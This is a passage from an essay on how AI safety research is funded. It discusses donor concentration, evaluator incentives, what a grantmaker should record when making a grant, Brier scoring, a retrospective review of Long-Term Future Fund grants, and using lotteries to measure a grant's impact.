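Because Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of this year's money, other funders will find it hard to support an agenda it ignores. To give such an agenda a tenth of the total, the other twelve funders on Manifund's list would have to spend about 22% of their combined budgets on it. Researchers know this, and many will choose topics that the largest funder is likely to support, which can narrow the range of agendas before anyone submits a proposal.

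The number of separate funds makes the field look more diverse than it is. Tallinn pays for most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants and was the largest expected donor to the first round of Lightcone Commons. He also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, which has over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, planned to give about $5 million to the first Commons round. Moskovitz and Tallinn together accounted for about 60% of the money Habryka listed for that round.

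Still, one donor can pay for several independent judgements. Tallinn's twelve recommenders in 2025 disagreed enough that they supported a wide range of small theoretical projects, with $593,000 going to Sam Eisenstat's research programme and $258,000 to John Wentworth's research. Coefficient could similarly let outside judges whose views differ from its staff's allocate a tenth of its alignment budget. This would protect agendas from its staff's blind spots, although not from a fall in its donors' wealth.

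Payment can weaken the judges' independence. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons receive 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This is a sensible way to attract busy experts, but it rewards them for being popular with rich donors. A fixed fee would remove that incentive.

### What to write down when making a grant

Funders can learn which judges to trust only if they compare past judgements with results. They can't rely on memory, because people who know how a project turned out tend to think they expected it. A grantmaker should therefore spend half an hour recording a few things before the money goes out.

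| Record | Example | Use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with dates | "70% that another group reproduces the main result by June 2028" | Testing whether the judge's probabilities are accurate |
| The main reason for the grant | "Nobody else is testing collusion between agents from different companies" | Finding out whether the grant succeeded for the expected reason |
| The runner-up | "We would otherwise have funded the debate project" | Comparing the grant with what the money could have bought |
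| Objections | "One judge thinks the method will fail on larger models" | Identifying people who notice real problems |

The Brier score for a forecast is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

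A funder needs quite a few forecasts before the scores are reliable. If a grantmaker gives 20 projects a 70% chance of success each, and that estimate is right, there is still about a 5% chance that ten or fewer will succeed. With five projects, even an excellent judge could easily look poor. Small funders can make several forecasts about each grant or combine their records.

It is easy to leave the runner-up out of the record of a grant decision, but a funder needs it to discover good grants that it failed to make. Two years later, someone can check whether the rejected team found other money and what it produced. If the rejected projects did as well as the funded ones, the funder's selection added little.

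### Why success is hard to see

Forecasts can cover papers, reproduced results and whether a company adopts a method, but the funder cares whether the grant made a catastrophe less likely. If a grant reduces that risk from 10% to 9%, the funder can't observe the difference. Nobody would be evaluating grants after a catastrophe, and there will probably not be one whether or not the grant is made.

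Visible results can also mislead. A popular paper may help companies train stronger models without making them safer. A theorist who proves that an approach can't work may save the field ten years but look like a failure if reviewers count only useful methods. An AI company might have developed a grantee's technique a few months later anyway. Reviewers therefore have to judge what would have happened without the grant, and they will disagree about that for the same reasons they disagreed about the agenda at the start.

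Nuño Sempere published one of the few systematic reviews of AI safety grants in 2021. He looked at 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019, not all of them for AI research, and sorted them by how they had turned out:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
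| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very uncertain | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge, 11 did at least as well as expected. This is a respectable result for small grants to people who often had little track record. But after two years or more, he was still very uncertain about grants that made up 36% of the money. The verdicts come from one reviewer, and "as expected" is a weak standard if the fund expected little. We also can't tell from his review whether a different set of 23 applicants would have done better.

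A funder could learn more from a lottery. If it draws lots among 80 good proposals and funds 40, the two groups should be similar at the start, so later differences are probably due to the grants. Suppose that two years later 75% of the funded researchers and 50% of the others are still working on alignment. That gap is 2.4 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A gap of ten percentage points would be too small to distinguish from chance. The lottery would show whether the money changed what people did, though it wouldn't measure the risk of catastrophe either.

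Staff who review their own grants have a reason to be generous. Young suggests paying for outside investigations of the large funders and platforms, including ones that the funders might find uncomfortable. An outsider could pick ten past grants at random, read the original forecasts and spend two days reviewing each grant. At $2,000 a day, this would cost $40,000, less than 0.1% of a $50 million budget.
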